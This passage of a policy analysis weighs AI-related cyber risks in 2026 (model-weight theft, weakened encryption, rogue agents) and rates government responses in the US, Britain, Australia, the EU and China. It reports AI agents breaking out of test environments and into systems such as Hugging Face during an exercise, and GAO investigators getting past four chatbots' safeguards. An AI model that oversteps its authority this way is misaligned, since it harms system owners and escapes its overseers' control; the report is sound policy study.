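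Criminal law fits these cases badly because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and here nobody did. The 18 recommendations that followed the Australian investigation in November include compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and a review of the criminal law. Both are sensible given the evidence so far. A ban on agents would be disproportionate, because the known cases involved a developer's own research, which the developer can contain without withdrawing the product from everyone else.

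### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run and can use it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND (2024) made this the subject of a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI laboratories. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and bribed employees to an armed break-in, and defines five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop:

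| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At level 2, a company keeps its weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its defences. At level 3, only a few employees may work with the weights, using software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit slows theft much more than normal use, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes while its answers are short pieces of text. At one megabyte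 a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, but the connection could still carry more than 100,000 words of answers every second. RAND calls these lists a starting point, not a standard that anyone can certify.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes this to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. According to Free Press Journal (2026), Anthropic admitted in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and said that no other leading developer's would either. This admission is better evidence than the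 anonymously sourced rating, and it supports the same conclusion. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of security, according to Protothema.

No public evidence shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights from either company. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, though Meta had already been sharing it with researchers.

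It is less certain how much a theft would matter. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months in AISI's tests, so a stolen model might put a thief ahead for only that long. The thief would also need advanced chips to run it at scale. But a few months with a model that finds zero-days could be enough for one large campaign against companies with no connection to the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that tight security would alarm rivals, but that is a weak reason to leave weights within reach of spies, and inspections could address part of the concern.

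Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The criteria support her view. A developer loses sales if someone steals its model, but the attacks that follow harm others, and tighter security slows its research while competitors carry on. It also can't know which of its employees a foreign intelligence service has approached. A government can share that information, test the defences with its own best hackers, and require a certain level of security for the most capable models, so that no developer falls behind by complying. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further, proposing a national effort to reach RAND's top security level.

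Even perfect protection for model weights would not protect the methods that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to these methods, which are harder to contain because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. Trying to stop that completely would mean isolating researchers from their colleagues elsewhere, a much greater burden than a slower network connection.

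### Weakened encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on that difficulty. A large quantum computer could recover the primes quickly, so the American standards body NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, based on other mathematical problems.

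On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*) and did not name the affected systems (The Paypers). In a separate announcement the same day, the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" and told the operators of secret and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call.

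The two messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but together they caused alarm. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then tried to calm people. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the flaws had always been in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that NIST's new standards were unaffected and that they would adopt them in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

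Outsiders can't check most of this, because the companies are withholding their methods. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to change over quickly. The NSA's guidance accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which the agency would hardly do if it thought someone could soon break RSA at that length.

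A message can be at risk long before anyone can read it, because spies can store it and wait. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change over to safe encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

*x + y > z*

Suppose diplomatic messages must stay secret for 15 years, the changeover takes 4, and the old encryption lasts another 10. A message sent just before the changeover ends in year 4 must stay secret until year 19, but an adversary who has stored it can read it from year 10. An online card payment that needs protection for only a few days is safe on the same timetable. Mathematical discoveries by AI could shorten the time the old encryption lasts (*z*), and a government can reduce only the changeover time (*y*). An order that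 President Trump signed in June set changeover deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest.

The changeover carries a risk because the new methods could also have weaknesses. Two days before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found with unreleased models, on lattice cryptography, which NIST's main post-quantum standards use. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the NSA kept those standards in its guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this attack. But Anthropic wrote that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". It therefore makes sense to build systems that can switch methods easily and to keep alternatives ready. NIST has already approved one signature method that doesn't use lattices.

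Encryption almost fully meets the test for state action. Banks, hospitals and private citizens depend on encryption methods that none of them chose, and no company can switch alone because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Governments can set common deadlines and refuse to buy products that don't meet them.

Governments are less trustworthy when they keep security flaws secret. The NSA defends American codes and breaks foreign ones, which gives it a reason to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. The WannaCry ransomware spread using a tool that the NSA had built and lost control of. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, which the companies appear to be continuing. A short delay before publishing a dangerous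 method is reasonable. Halting the research would leave the next weakness for someone else to find, so it needs a much better justification than the public has seen.

### The six risks ranked

The ranking below is a judgement about how strong the reasons are for new state action. It gives most weight to severity and to the need for tools that only a state has. Readers who want proof of harm from AI before the state acts would rank rogue agents and crime higher, since those risks have the clearest cases so far.

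| Risk, strongest case first | Harm to outsiders | Evidence | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disruption of critical infrastructure | Loss of power, water or care, possibly deaths | Strong on foreign access; AI's part rests mainly on tests | Security standards, funding, manual backups, shared intelligence, deterrence |
| 2. Weakened encryption | Loss of secrecy for almost everyone | Agencies and two developers confirm weaknesses; details are secret and no widespread threat is immediate | Common deadlines, purchasing rules, alternative methods |
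| 3. Theft of model weights | Attacks with a stolen model that has no safeguards | Anthropic admits the gap; no known state theft | Required security levels, government testing and intelligence |
| 4. Espionage at scale | Loss of state secrets and private data | Strong on spying, moderate on AI's share | Existing counter-intelligence, notice to victims, rules for carriers |
| 5. Agents that exceed their authority | Limited so far | Strong, from a few incidents | Fast compulsory reporting, containment rules, clearer liability |
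| 6. Crime against small organisations | Small in each case, possibly large in total | Good individual cases, poor totals | Policing, safe default settings, help with basic security |

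## What governments have done and how well it works

Reporting deadlines, security levels for model weights and minimum standards for utilities all need a government that can make companies comply. Governments have so far mostly asked. The main measures in early December 2026 differ a great deal in how far they bind the developer of a frontier model:

| Measure | Status | What developers do | Who can stop a release |
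|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force since June | Offer government testers early access, if they choose | Nobody, under the order |
| White House accord (US) | Signed in September | Promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Nobody |
| Incident reporting (Britain, Australia) | Planned | Report serious incidents | Nobody |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | Assess risks, protect models, report incidents | European Commission, within the EU |
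| Registration (China) | In force | Pass government checks before opening a public service | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER (US) | Proposed | Submit to testing or audits | Commerce Department |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes that threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting CISA and White House advisers.

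The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, who are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. For example, if a developer plans to give a covered model to fifty banks and software companies on 1 March, government testers could have it from 30 January, and the public might not get it until summer.

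Each step depends on the developer's consent. An early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Less than two weeks after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to stop two Anthropic models.

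The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three more ways the order could miss a danger: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. It adds that when a government collects details of models and software flaws in one place, it gives spies a better target.

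The rest of the order is about defence. It asks CISA to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and tells prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into a computer.

### What has been carried out

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, about two weeks after it was due on 2 July (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share information about flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

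Suppose five companies run similar models on the same free program and each finds the same 40 flaws. The volunteers who maintain the program receive 200 reports. If each report takes half an hour to read, they spend 100 hours reading before fixing anything. A clearinghouse that merged the duplicates would cut this to 20 hours, and could also tell them which of the 40 flaws an attacker would use first.

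In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. This seems right. Gold Eagle could help a hospital with 300 known flaws and time to fix 20 choose which 20, but it does not provide the staff to fix the rest. Funding is also uncertain because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA helps to run Gold Eagle, so a company that reports a flaw also has to trust that the agency will want it fixed quickly.

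The framework for testing models was due on 1 August. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) quotes an official as saying that the administration had finished it, but the official gave no details. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know that officials met the deadline, but can't tell from these reports how many models the government has tested under the framework or whether a test has ever led a developer to change anything.

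*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress had already called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in August. The administration defends its approach in the order, which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The approach, with sixty days from signature to framework, was far faster than any legislature has managed.

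### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement at the White House. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a hostile opinion piece, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal risk controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank. The digest also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft.

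A group of presidential advisers called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the work. Its name follows an order issued the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the group, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is vice chair. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the project did not include CISA, even though it is the agency that advises power companies and hospitals on security.

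The force met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review compliance.

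The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can describe what a company does but has little basis for failing it. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial audits have the same weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect financial auditors. In early October, a ten-person committee to oversee the accord was only under consideration. None of the dates announced in December is for publishing an auditor's findings.

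The accord may still have some legal force. American consumer protection law can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about its safety controls. But both remedies come after the damage, and neither lets an official stop a release.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gives the strongest reason to doubt voluntary promises in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that spends an extra month on safety falls behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to do less than it would if all had to do the same. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes Trump's reply to calls for regulation, that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will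 destroy the world a "hoax". A month of testing would hardly bankrupt anyone, though his first objection would matter if a rule were very expensive. His second doesn't address Schiff's concern about attacks on the financial system, which would be serious even if AI posed no threat to the world as a whole.

The government has moved a little towards firmer rules on reporting. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways for utilities and banks to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire in December, and renewing it would be a simpler way to help.

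### Three bills in Congress

In the first days of December, members of Congress put forward two new bills and a revised version of a third. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they assign the testing differently:

| Bill | Who tests | How the government could block a model |
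|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator could refuse the licence that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

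The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require testing before a company uses a model internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an exercise. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, which would fill part of the gap in criminal law, where an offense depends on a person having meant to break in. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI systems that do AI research.

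The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle kept doubling at AISI's estimated rate of once every 4.7 months, it would become about 14 times as long in that time (2^(18/4.7)). The delay is a serious weakness, though a regulator needs time to hire people who can judge a frontier model. Without them, the Secretary would have to base emergency orders on the developer's own account or a rival's complaint, as with the export order in June.

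The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every developer of such a model would have had to publish information about it and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a safety plan and a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. WLRN reported that the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

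The number of operations used to train a model is fairly easy to check, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the R1 model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the threshold. The classified benchmark tests what a model can do directly, but nobody outside the government can check the test.

Congress has also changed its position on overriding state laws. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, which the July bill would have replaced with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have let the federal government block models and would also have overridden state laws in a similar way. None of the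 three December proposals would override stronger state laws. For now, state laws bind American developers more than any federal measure on frontier safety does. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

None of the three bills is close to passing. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed.

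### The Government Accountability Office's test

People who want compulsory testing often cite an experiment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO published its report on 18 November (summarised in MeriTalk, 2026). In the spring of 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about killing many people with a bomb, and the other two to one about damaging the economy by attacking the electrical grid.

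All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past each one's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained usable information. They then assembled attack plans, tested what they safely could, and concluded with experts' help that the plans were largely viable.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the chatbots. The test also covered only one point in time, and the companies said they had been strengthening their safeguards. A larger problem is that the investigators added outside sources and their own experience to the chatbots' answers. OpenAI asked which details came from which source. No second group of investigators planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed.

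Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, said it showed that Congress must act quickly. The audit supports regular testing by outsiders, because a small team found in half a day what four large companies had failed to prevent. It gives weaker support to a power to block releases, since the GAO did not show that a safer version was possible or that the information was hard to find elsewhere. Executive Order 14409 would not have covered half of the test, because that half concerned a bomb plot rather than a model's cyber capabilities.

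### Britain and Australia

The British government chose to regulate AI incidents before AI models. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the changes would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, AI risks to essential services, and reviews after something goes wrong. Officials are also working on ways to contain AI agents that break into systems.

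Including near misses in the reporting duty is a good choice. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near-collisions, and an agent that probes a hospital's network but fails to get in can be just as informative. How much the duty achieves will depend on its definitions. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told the magazine that a reporting rule also needs someone to monitor agents as they run, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

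AISI is one of the few public bodies that publish detailed tests of frontier models, but it has no legal right to access them. The Trump administration blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, but Narayan has since announced that AISI has resumed its work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, argued that AISI needed legal powers because a tester that relies on goodwill can lose its access and can't keep an unsafe model off the market. The interruption showed that AISI can lose access, but a British law might not have prevented it, because the developers are American and must also obey Washington.

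Australia's government wants developers to report rogue agents to the victim and to the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The government hoped to introduce the law by the end of 2026. The 18 recommendations made in November, after the Medicare investigation, support the same approach. Telling the victim directly is the most useful part, because a government can't fix a security flaw it doesn't know about.

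### The European Union and China

The EU already has most of the powers that American lawmakers are debating. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but does not need approval before releasing it.

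Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it there. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's rules are public and a company can challenge a decision in court, so they are more transparent than anything in Washington. But they are slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers then had to adapt it hurriedly to chatbots, according to CSIS' *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Commission couldn't fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years after the proposal. The act also largely exempts models that are still in development, so it might not cover an agent that escapes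 from a laboratory before release. A European order can keep a model out of Europe but can't stop a criminal elsewhere from using it.

China controls its own developers more tightly, mostly for political reasons. Under 2023 rules, a company must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and for the models to refuse at least 95 percent of those they should not answer. The standard's list of risks starts with content that could undermine state power or national unity.

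China checks models before release, and its companies still produce some of the best open-weight models in the world, so a government can do this without destroying its AI industry. But the checks do little to stop models from helping with hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted every attack that British and American testers requested.

China also requires companies that learn of a flaw in their products to report it to the government within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. A compulsory clearinghouse can therefore give information about flaws to attackers as well as defenders. Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a company that suspects the NSA of keeping flaws secret for its own use can choose not to take part.

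### Who checks the testers?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

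This would improve the tests, but it would make them independent only of the developers. Many of these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a centre may hesitate to tell its main customer that it is wrong. Inspectors who report to Congress would be more independent of the department, and the GAO has shown that auditors can run useful tests without relying on the intelligence agencies.

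Richards and Arrington (2026) argue for independent oversight in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, citing the agents that broke out of test environments. The incidents are good evidence for this, because in several of them outsiders noticed before the developer said anything. If a company can miss its own agents' break-ins or delay reporting them, its account of its safeguards also needs independent checking.

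Independence would also protect developers from the government. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the power to help choose trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon makes this worry more than theoretical. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised the June export order because officials had improvised with laws written for other purposes and gave the company "no due process". It wants Congress to write a proper procedure. A statute with published grounds, a time limit and a right of appeal would bind officials as well as companies, so some people who distrust regulators may prefer it to a voluntary system backed by unpredictable threats.

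### Do the restrictions waste time?

Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that restrictions can do more harm than the misuse they prevent. After Mythos appeared, the White House wanted American companies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models. It then abruptly shut off access after learning that unauthorised people had used restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards of public ones. The article argues for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some criminals get them too.

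Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so a full 30-day review that delayed a model's release to trusted partners would use up roughly a seventh to a quarter of that time. The order need not cause any delay, however, because a developer can share the model while finishing its own tests. Agencies that receive it early can also start work on their own systems.

Giving the model to everyone at once is better than restricting access first only if defenders repair more than about half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. Large software companies probably meet that threshold, and many hospitals do not. A short period of restricted access therefore makes sense if it includes the right defenders and somebody pays for the repairs.

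Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Clayton in November that this was not happening fast enough. "Our defences are not keeping pace," they wrote, as quoted in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Their examples included flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Government sites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP. The senators asked for defensive AI tools and security standards for agents.

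The administration says it is already speeding up. In the joint statement on cryptography of 2 December, it described a "whole-of-government" effort with AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and promised to give infrastructure operators the information they need for upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The statement gave no timetable for banks or hospitals. The homeland security secretary had blamed a series of outages in November on old computers rather than attacks. This is a fair correction to the senators' alarm, but it is also a reason to spend more on replacing those computers.

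The people who most need help still can't find out whether they are eligible. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in October that the government had no public criteria for trusted partners, and proposed that the standards body NIST publish some. A list of the functions that qualify, such as running a water plant or maintaining widely used software, would let a rural hospital know whether to apply without giving attackers any technical help.
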